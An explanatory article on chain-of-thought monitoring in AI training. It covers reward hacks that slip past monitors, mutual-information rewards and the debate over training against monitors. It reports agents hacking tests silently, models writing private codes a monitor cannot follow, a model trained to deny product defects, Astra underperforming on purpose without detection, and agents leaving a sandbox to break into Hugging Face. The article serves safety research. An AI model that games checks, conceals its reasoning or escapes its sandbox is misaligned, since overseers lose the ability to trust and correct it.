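This limits what a developer can gain by updating a monitor as the policy changes. Training still favours the hack after the value of every unflagged pass is lowered, because the hack passes 70% of the time and honest work only 38%. Once 90% of attempts are silent hacks, an updated evaluator rewards each unflagged pass with only about 0.06, but the hack still earns nearly twice as much as honest work on average. The hack loses this advantage only if a pass is worth nothing, which also removes the reward for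 honest work.

An updated monitor could still show a developer that the agent has become worse, or help choose between two finished agents. But for training to reward genuine solutions over hacks, the monitor has to find a difference between them in the evidence it reads. Updating can help if the hacks leave traces that the old monitor didn't recognize. Anwar and colleagues suggest training the monitor on the agent's own prompts, reasoning and outputs, so that it predicts more accurately what the agent does after writing a given text. This needs no labels for cheating.

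### Modelling what a machine or a person believes

B is hard to specify for human evaluators because people's beliefs differ. A language model monitor is much easier to study. A developer can give it the same text a thousand times, change one sentence and measure the effect, or ask it to predict the code that will follow a chain of thought. The developer has also usually written the definition of cheating, so they don't have to infer what is valuable from the monitor's verdicts. The ambiguity in Theorem 5.2 concerns the evaluator's values, so it matters much less here.

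More queries don't help the monitor, though, if the evidence about an episode is missing from the text. The correction also requires a training system with access to what the evaluator can't see, because otherwise the reward can't distinguish a hidden failure from an honest stop. OpenAI's training system had access to the agent's code changes, so it would be simpler to show them to the monitor. Modelling the monitor's belief is more useful when the evidence is available but the monitor can't use it, for instance because a program is too long or difficult.

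Lang and Forré simplify the belief by describing it in terms of features, which are properties of an episode that the evaluator cares about. Let λ be the actual strengths of the features in an episode, ε the strengths the evaluator believes they have, and R the value of each feature. Then

true return = the sum of λ · R over all features,
evaluator's score = the sum of ε · R over all features.

For the robot hand in front of the ball, the feature "grasping" had an actual strength of 0 and a believed strength of 1. An algorithm given both values would attribute the approval to grasping, and would then reward only real grasps.

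This can also leave an ambiguity. If the raters believe in every video that the hand is both near the ball and grasping it, they could be approving of either. Their rating of a video in which the hand is near the ball but plainly not grasping it would resolve the ambiguity. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity remains if the believed feature strengths linearly cover every combination that is possible in the environment.

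Lang and Forré show that the algorithm can use a different set of features from the evaluator's if a linear map translates that set into the evaluator's in a way consistent with the evaluator's beliefs. They propose to build such a set from the internal representations of large general-purpose models, which may already contain concepts similar to human ones. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is theoretical. The training system also has to find out each feature's actual strength. This is easy for a simulated hand, but it is most of the problem when the feature is the correctness of a mathematical proof that the evaluator can't follow.

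Lang and colleagues mention two alternatives to modelling beliefs. A developer could combine a few resource-intensive evaluations based on full information with many that take fewer resources, or let the evaluator question the policy about what it did. Questioning the policy would require a way to get truthful answers from it, a problem they described in 2024 as unsolved.

### Rewarding text that predicts the output

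None of these methods changes what the agent writes. Training can, but the agent may be able to satisfy a new training signal without becoming easier to monitor.

Anwar and colleagues tried two signals, which they added to the reward for passing the task's check and the reward for avoiding the monitor's flag. The first is based on the mutual information between the chain of thought Z and the output O, given the prompt X. The agent makes 16 attempts at each prompt. For each attempt, the algorithm calculates

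log π(O | X, Z) − log [the average of π(O | X, Z′) over all 16 chains of thought Z′].

The score is high if an output is much more likely after its own chain of thought than after the others. Suppose an output has a probability of 80% after its own chain of thought and 5% after each of the other 15. The average over all 16 is 9.7%, and the score is log(0.80 / 0.097), or about 2.1. If all 16 chains of thought are the same vague phrase, the score is 0. Anwar and colleagues divide the score by the length of the output, multiply it by a constant and cap the result.

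The second signal, called the oracle, uses correct labels for cheating. It adds 1 point when the monitor's verdict is right and subtracts 1 when it is wrong. They include it as an optimistic comparison, since a developer wouldn't normally have such labels.

| Task | Reward | Hacking | Genuine solutions | Monitor's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "honest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task and monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
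| Python | With mutual information | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Python | With oracle | 5.5% | 79.3% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Mathematics | With mutual information | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Mathematics | With oracle | 0.7% | 25.6% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Lean | With mutual information | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% | 74.3% |
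| Lean | With oracle | 6.3% | 31.9% | 80.8% | 93.7% |

Both signals greatly reduced hacking. Their effect on monitoring is much less clear. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the mutual information term keeps the monitor accurate, but the last column, calculated from the hacking rates, shows that the monitor did about as well as always answering "honest" would, or worse. Its accuracy rose mainly because there were fewer hacks to miss. We can't tell from these figures whether it became better at recognizing the hacks that remained.

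The reduction in hacking probably comes from the combination of rewards. An agent that announces a hack is likely to lose the monitor's reward, and one that hacks after an unrelated or misleading text loses the mutual information reward. An honest agent can earn both. The oracle works more directly, as the rewards on the Python tasks show:

| Attempt | Task and monitor | With oracle |
|---|---|---|
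| Genuine solution, not flagged | 2 | 3 |
| Honest failure, not flagged | 1 | 2 |
| Open hack, flagged | 0 | 1 |
| Silent hack, not flagged | 2 | 1 |

With the oracle, even an honest failure earns more than either kind of hack. The reward now includes the true labels, so hacking should fall. The mutual information term adds at most 0.5 points on these tasks, so an honest failure can earn up to 1.5, while a silent hack with merely uninformative text still earns 2. The agent can therefore still gain by hacking silently on problems it can't solve.

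The mutual information term needs no labels, but it needs tuning. In one set of runs with a small model, a cap that was too low failed to prevent hacking, and one that was too high led to degenerate outputs that scored well on mutual information. A developer who can't measure hacking independently would have trouble finding the right setting.

An agent could also raise its score by copying the output into its chain of thought, which would give no new information to a monitor that can already read the output. On the Lean task, 53% of chains of thought contained the complete final output after training with the mutual information term, compared with none after training on the true reward. Anwar and colleagues found that the agent was often drafting a statement before committing to it. When they removed the copied passages, the monitor's accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points on any task.

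Anwar and colleagues then trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice science questions and told it that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The model repeated its answer in 55% of chains of thought, up from 4%. A judge found that it explicitly tried to exploit the scoring in only about 1% of attempts. The estimated mutual information was 26% higher than without the explanation, a difference they don't consider meaningful.

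The most serious weakness is that the score uses the agent's own probabilities. If an agent invents a code that only it can read, its chain of thought still predicts its output, so the score remains high. Anwar and colleagues tested for this in the equation-solving task, where the agent earns a reward for making the monitor expect a wrong answer. They added the mutual information term in five runs with the 3-billion-parameter model. In one run, the agent stopped misleading the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three, it partly misled the monitor, sometimes by writing down mistakes that it then ignored. In the fifth, it developed text that the monitor couldn't follow and had by far the highest mutual information, but it could no longer solve the equations. A more capable model might develop such text and still solve them. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the score with another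 model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, though this would again train the agent to satisfy a particular reader.

### Repairing a model that has learned to conceal

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, the follow-up by Anwar and colleagues, rewards mutual information in a separate training stage, with no task reward, labels or monitor. Scores above the 75th percentile in a group all count the same, so the training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. A constraint also limits how far the outputs that follow a given chain of thought can drift from the starting model's, which discourages the model from giving familiar phrases a new private meaning. However, if the starting model already has a private code, the constraint would tend to preserve it.

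The researchers applied this to the agent that had learned to hack Python tasks while evading the monitor. The last column is the average hacking rate multiplied by the share of hacks the monitor missed.

| Agent | Hacking | Genuine solutions | Recall | False positive rate | Undetected hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 85% |
| Mutual information only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 5% |
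| With the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 17% |

Without the constraint, undetected hacks almost disappeared, but most attempts simply failed. With the constraint, nearly half of the attempts were genuine solutions. A flag also became useful evidence of a hack, since about 78% of flagged attempts were hacks, compared with 27% of all attempts.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which a model behaves as before but explains itself better, from replacement, in which both the text and the behaviour change. The repair was mostly replacement. Even if recall had stayed at 1.4%, the lower hacking rate would have produced about six-sevenths of the drop in undetected hacks. The researchers also swapped the two agents' chains of thought and found that the repaired agent had mainly learned to write reasoning that the old agent would already have turned into correct code. The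 result thus depends on the model having a better behaviour available that goes with more informative text, which an agent that can succeed only by cheating does not have.

Two other models had lost monitorability for different reasons. One was a customer service model that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and to reason less openly about it. The repair reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of conversations involving a defect and raised the monitor's recall on the remaining denials from 39.5% to 93.1%. The other model had learned to reason more briefly. On a set of difficult science questions, the repair recovered 56% of its lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. However, its monitorability had originally fallen only slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale, as rated by a language model.

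The best evidence that the method does more than raise its own score comes from a model that had not been damaged first. On three safety benchmarks, two monitors read part of the model's chain of thought and predicted whether its answer would be unsafe. Their balanced accuracy rose by 3 to 11 points after the training. Neither monitor had been used in the training, so a private code learned there wouldn't have helped them. The paper leaves open whether the gains would last if the model were later trained against a monitor, and whether the method works on concealment that arises on its own in more capable agents.

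### Telling the model what its reward favours

Yan and Hewitt put a description of the actual reward into the prompts of the models that learned to hack without ever mentioning it, because those models reasoned mainly about what their prompts asked for.

The researchers don't assume that the developer knows what is wrong with the reward. During a first training run, they save attempts and scores on 50 prompts. A language model then compares high-scoring and low-scoring attempts on the five prompts with the most varied scores, and writes eight possible descriptions of what the reward favours. The researchers keep the description that most increases the untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. For the judging task, one description was that the reward favoured Gemini's response regardless of quality.

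A second training run then starts from the original model. Half of the attempts at each prompt include the description, but the model trains on all of them as if it had not been there, so it learns to state the aim without it. If every attempt included the description, nearly all of the chains of thought would mention the aim, so the differences in reward wouldn't favour mentioning it.

The monitor's recall rose from 18% to 85% on average. The score for identifying wrongly trained models rose from 0.17 to 0.59, and the score for flagging individual hacks rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The second gain was smaller partly because, on the coding task, a program that fails every test doesn't count as a hack even if the model was trying to write a faulty one. A correct flag on such an attempt counts as a false alarm. The monitor also raised real false alarms, especially on the judging task, where models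 trained on the correct reward stated that they should score responses equally regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged this as a hidden aim.

The reward in this method doesn't depend on how the chain of thought looks to a monitor. Statements of the aim become more common because they help the model earn the reward for its output. To test whether the new text carried more information about the hack, Yan and Hewitt gave the untrained models chains of thought from before and after the change. On the coding task, the new ones raised the hacking rate by 28 points more than the old ones, and included directives such as "We need to produce buggy solution". On the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit about equally often with either set. Stating the aim there made the hack easier for the monitor to recognize but had little additional effect on what the models did.

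The method doesn't stop the hacking, which fell only from 87% to 79% on average. It also rewards a model for openly planning to do the opposite of what it was asked, a habit that might carry over to other tasks. The description may be more valuable than the second training run, because if it correctly states that the reward favours Gemini, a developer can repair the reward before training the model again.

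## Whether to train against monitors

A developer with a working monitor has to decide whether to use its verdicts in the reward. Doing so may make the agent cheat less often, but it can also make the monitor less reliable for detecting whether the agent cheats. OpenAI's 2025 experiment showed both effects, so people who accept its results can still disagree about what to do.

### The case for keeping monitors out of the reward

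OpenAI recommended that developers of frontier reasoning models not apply strong supervision to the chain of thought, because a small gain in capability may not be worth losing a good monitor. Light supervision had produced a more capable and better-behaved agent, but OpenAI advised "extreme caution" even with that. An unsupervised chain of thought may contain text that a company can't show its customers. OpenAI suggested having a separate model summarize or clean it, so that the pressure to produce presentable text falls on that model instead.

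Mowshowitz proposes a stricter rule, that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the method that led to it or on any technique for analysing that method. The rule covers tools that read internal activations as well as chain-of-thought monitors, and it forbids even light pressure. Mowshowitz also counts indirect influence, such as changing a model because of something the monitor found. Taken literally, this would forbid repairing a faulty test that a monitor had exposed, which would leave little reason to have the monitor. He seems to want developers to ration this pressure rather than avoid it entirely, because he calls it precious and tells them to use it wisely.

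The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took a softer line in its *Issue Brief* of January 2026. The brief recommends that developers, all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and train them only to produce better outputs and actions. It also declines to recommend that companies publish their models' internal reasoning, because publication would give companies a reason to tidy it up. It allows that process supervision, which may require training the chain of thought itself, could prove worth using even if it makes models harder to monitor.

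A penalty like the one in OpenAI's experiment falls between these positions. It was meant to make the agent solve tasks honestly, so a developer could describe it as training for better actions, which the Forum accepts. Under the theory, it matters only whether a silent hack earns as much reward as honest work, whatever the developer's purpose, and in that experiment it did. Anwar and colleagues present their own method, which rewards informative text, as a way to avoid training against a monitor. Read literally, the Forum's advice counts against this method too, because it trains the reasoning for monitorability rather than for better outputs and actions, even though the Forum wants to protect monitorability. Mowshowitz's rule forbids any training of the reasoning.

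A developer can make reasoning easier to monitor by running a smaller model for longer, and OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax. Leaving a monitor out of the reward also means losing the honest solutions that a penalty would have produced early in training. Mowshowitz thinks companies should accept such sacrifices out of self-interest, since customers would pay several times as much for an AI system that was 10% more reliable on important tasks. He concedes that part of the benefit goes to the public, so companies will be tempted to do too little to keep their models easy to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom he quotes, was more pessimistic. He predicted in 2025 that developers would find ways for models to reason in something other than text, and would then have to give up readable reasoning, fall behind their competitors, or coordinate.

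### What a clean report is worth

The argument for keeping a monitor out of training is mainly that training against it weakens the evidence it provides. The absence of a flag is informative only if the monitor would probably have flagged a problem if there had been one. When training rewards the agent for avoiding flags, the agent can earn that reward by working honestly or by cheating in ways the monitor misses, so the absence of a flag no longer distinguishes between the two.

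Suppose 30 out of 100 attempts are cheats, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. If it catches 95% of the cheats, 68 attempts get a clean report, and 1.5 of these are cheats. A clean report then lowers the probability of cheating from 30% to about 2%. If the monitor catches only 2% of the cheats, about 96 attempts get a clean report, and 29.4 of these are cheats. A clean report then raises the probability of cheating slightly, to about 31%, because the monitor flags a larger share of honest attempts than of cheats.

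This comparison omits one possible benefit of training against the monitor, which is a reduction in cheating. The next table uses the earlier hypothetical case in which cheating falls from 60% to 30% while recall falls from 95% to 2%. The false positive rate is still 5%.

| Per 100 attempts | Monitor kept out of the reward | Monitor in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 60 | 30 |
| Attempts with a clean report | 41 | 96 |
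| Honest attempts among these | 38 | 66.5 |
| Cheats among these | 3 (7%) | 29.4 (31%) |

If a developer discards the flagged attempts, the agent trained against the monitor produces far more honest work than the agent trained without it, but also nearly ten times as many undetected cheats. If every honest attempt solves the task and is worth 1 point, the agent trained without the monitor is the better choice whenever an undetected cheat subtracts more than about 1.1 points. A bug in a throwaway script may do less harm than that, but a hidden flaw in a security system would do much more.

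Developers also use monitors to judge a whole model. Suppose a model either never cheats or cheats in 10% of its attempts, and both seem equally likely beforehand. A monitor with no false alarms reads 100 attempts and flags none. If the monitor's recall is 95%, a cheating model would produce this result only about once in 20,000 times, so the developer can be almost certain that the model doesn't cheat. If the recall is 2%, a cheating model would produce it 82% of the time, and the probability that the model cheats falls only from 50% to 45%.

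In practice the developer doesn't know the monitor's recall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has left the monitor unable to detect any of the cheating this model would do. The probability that the model cheats then can't fall below about 9%, however many clean reports the developer collects. Lowering it further requires evidence from another source about whether the monitor still works.

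Keeping the monitor out of the reward makes this kind of blindness less likely but can't rule it out. Yan and Hewitt trained models without a monitor in the reward, and their monitor still missed 82% of the hacks. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, warned in 2025 that the rule is not a panacea, because a sufficiently smart deceptive model can keep its deception out of its chain of thought.

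### The case for training on some monitors

Researchers who would include some monitors in the reward point out that all training for good behaviour relies on imperfect measures. Human raters can be fooled, and so can language models that grade answers against written principles. Developers train on both anyway, and the resulting models are helpful and honest in most situations. On this view, developers have to decide which flawed measures to train on and which to save for testing.

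The main claim is that several strong and varied detectors can make good behaviour easier to learn than hidden misbehaviour. An agent may well find a way past a monitor that reads only its reasoning. If another monitor reads the code and a third checks what the program does, the agent needs a hack that gets past all three, and it may never find one during training. Each added monitor also lowers what a silent hack earns on average. In the earlier numerical example, the silent hack was the best choice when it earned 0.7 on average, but honest work was better once that average dropped below 0.39.

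A group of monitors is harder to fool if its members have different evidence. Wong and colleagues found that language model judges share many weaknesses, and in experiments by Kumar and colleagues, giving a judge the missing source helped about ten times as much as replacing the judge. Three language models that read the same chain of thought are therefore much less than three times as hard to fool as one. Three monitors also produce more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, independently of the others, and a single flag removes the reward, about 14% of honest attempts lose it.

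A developer can also train on a monitor's findings without using a penalty. One proposal is to have a language model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, turn the description into a principle, and train the agent to reason about that principle and follow it. This should create less pressure to hide, because it doesn't reward a silent hack more than an open one. But it does shape the text that a monitor reads, and a model could learn to recite the principle more reliably than it follows it. Gentler methods also aren't always more effective, as Wong and colleagues found when they screened attempts with language model judges.

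Some supporters would train against monitors only to reduce reward hacking and careless work. They would exclude scheming, in which a model deliberately and secretly works against its developers, and would not deploy a model caught doing it. Critics reply that a model trained to keep everyday faults out of its reasoning may also stop writing down things that would reveal scheming, so the developer would lose that evidence to fix a lesser problem.

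The critics' more basic objection is that developers can't check the claim from inside the training setup. The training monitors flag neither good behaviour nor hidden misbehaviour, so a developer can only tell which of the two a run has produced more often by using a measure that played no part in training. Supporters think a developer can learn something by examining the setup and asking which outcome it makes easier. They also note that parents raise children without holding back half of their guidance to test the effect of the other half.

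The experiments favour the critics on this point. Anwar and colleagues trained three agents against their improved monitor with the same setup, and only one took up hacking. A developer couldn't have worked out from the setup alone which kind of agent a particular run had produced. In OpenAI's experiment, too, a developer who had only the monitor's reports would have had reason to think that cheating had almost disappeared. These results show why anyone who trains on several monitors needs a separate check. They don't show that such training fails, since neither experiment tried it with monitors that had substantially different evidence.

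### When a held-out monitor is really separate

Using a test to choose between finished models is different from training on it. Suppose that 20% of a developer's training recipes produce an honest model, and that a test passes 90% of honest models and 10% of dishonest ones. Of the models that pass, 69% are honest. If the developer instead adds the test to the reward and every model learns to pass it, only 20% of the passing models are honest, unless the training also makes some of them honest. The 69% holds only if the developer picks each recipe without regard to earlier results. A developer who keeps adjusting one recipe until its model passes is optimizing against the test by hand, although more slowly than a training algorithm would.

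A monitor kept out of the reward can also lose its value if it makes the same mistakes as the monitor in the reward. The damage to the three judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training was 70% to 80% as large as the damage to the judge in the reward. The agent discussed earlier cheats in 30% of its attempts and fools its training monitor almost every time. If a held-out monitor catches 95% of these cheats, a clean report from it lowers the probability of cheating to about 2%. If it shares most of the training monitor's blind spots and catches only 30%, a clean report lowers the probability only to 24%.

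Evaluating with a different model that reads the same text is therefore a weak form of separation, and evaluating with different evidence is a stronger one. In the 2025 experiment, OpenAI measured cheating by undoing the agent's changes to the tests and running them again, so the wording of the chain of thought could not affect the result. Activation probes also provide different evidence, although Wong and colleagues showed that training can shift the activations a probe reads. After training against a fixed probe, a developer can fit a new one to the finished model. Refitting the probe throughout the run might suppress hacking better, but it could also teach the model to represent its plans in a form that no probe can find.

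The critics consider the chain of thought the best candidate for a held-out measure, and it does contain detail that no output check can provide. But even a monitor kept out of the reward may not be fully independent of training, because training on answers can also change the reasoning the monitor reads. Redwood Research suspects this has happened with Claude.

The model may also know about the monitor. *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, in Financial Express, reports that when OpenAI told its GPT-6 Astra model that it was monitoring the chain of thought, the model sometimes wrote much less of it. In some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, the model wrote none and only called tools. Keeping a monitor out of the reward is necessary to avoid training the model to evade it, but a model that knows it is being monitored may still write less of its reasoning.

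### What developers do now

OpenAI's current guidelines are a compromise between the two camps. In September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI believes developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for automated graders that penalize attempts to exploit the training environment without seeing the model's chain of thought.

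So OpenAI advises penalising the bad actions a monitor detects and keeping the reasoning out of training, as held-out evidence. The theory gives this some support, because two hacks with the same actions earn the same reward whatever the agent wrote beforehand, so training doesn't directly favour the hack that the reasoning leaves out. Training still favours hacks whose actions look innocent, and a monitor has to catch those from the chain of thought. In OpenAI's 2025 frontier run, the monitor that saw only actions missed 40% of the hacks, and the monitor that also saw the reasoning missed 5%. OpenAI found that the actions-only monitor caught almost nothing that the other missed, so the reasoning exposed roughly seven in eight of the hacks that the actions alone did not. That ratio comes from two crude hacks in a run that penalised neither actions nor reasoning, and it could be much lower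 for an agent trained to make its actions look harmless.

The rule is also hard to follow, as OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought showed. Anthropic also says it doesn't train directly against the monitors on its training runs, but it has exposed reasoning to reward code by mistake several times. Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which describes flags as a reason to block a response, replace it with a safer action or review it more closely. A paper signed by employees doesn't bind their company, so it is weaker than a company policy.

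A larger difficulty is that monitorability can decline even when no monitor is in the reward. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

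Financial Express reports how often models altered their chain of thought as instructed when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. Astra did so 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the system card passage reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical post, also describes declines on the standard evaluations, which include tests without such instructions.

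OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging, but the number of flags is the amount of misbehaviour multiplied by the monitor's recall. If the monitor relied on the reasoning and its recall fell from 90% to 45%, flags would have halved even if behaviour had not changed. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment evaluations, so an actual improvement is plausible, but the flag count is weaker evidence for it because Astra also became harder to monitor.

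*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, examines two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control its chain of thought. Base models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and so can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. All of this can happen without training against a monitor. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect but concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

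Architecture may already have played a part. Fortune (2026) describes a report that Astra passes information repeatedly through some of its layers, so that part of its reasoning never appears as text. OpenAI researchers objected that the report had caused undue alarm, and said the company had set limits on the technique. Eight months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had advised developers to prefer architectures that need written text for long chains of reasoning, at least until other methods give as much insight. The advice applied only if all else was equal, which is seldom true for a company whose competitors are improving their models. Kokotajlo had predicted a choice close to this one.

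Developers have responded by measuring the decline and adding other kinds of monitoring. In April 2026 OpenAI released much of its monitorability test suite so that other companies could report comparable results. By November it was evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI monitors all of its frontier reinforcement learning runs with activation probes, models that review reasoning and tool use, and agents that can investigate full transcripts. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, this system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay tested the system on an attack its designers already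 knew about. But a few months earlier, when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service, the system flagged it within 15 minutes.

Four independent assessors will check some of this under agreements OpenAI signed in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. The value of a clean report from the monitor depends on the second question, which OpenAI can't settle with the monitor's own reports. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they won't have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

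In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He wants them to agree on limits that no one crosses until monitoring reaches a milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports. Perplexity bears directly on monitoring because models that predict text better can also do more without writing their reasoning down. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, therefore asks every frontier laboratory to publish how perplexity and monitorability are related in its own models. In 2025 OpenAI asked developers not to damage the chain of thought by training on it. Pachocki's proposal is for them to slow down, because restraint in training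 is no longer enough to keep the chain of thought informative.
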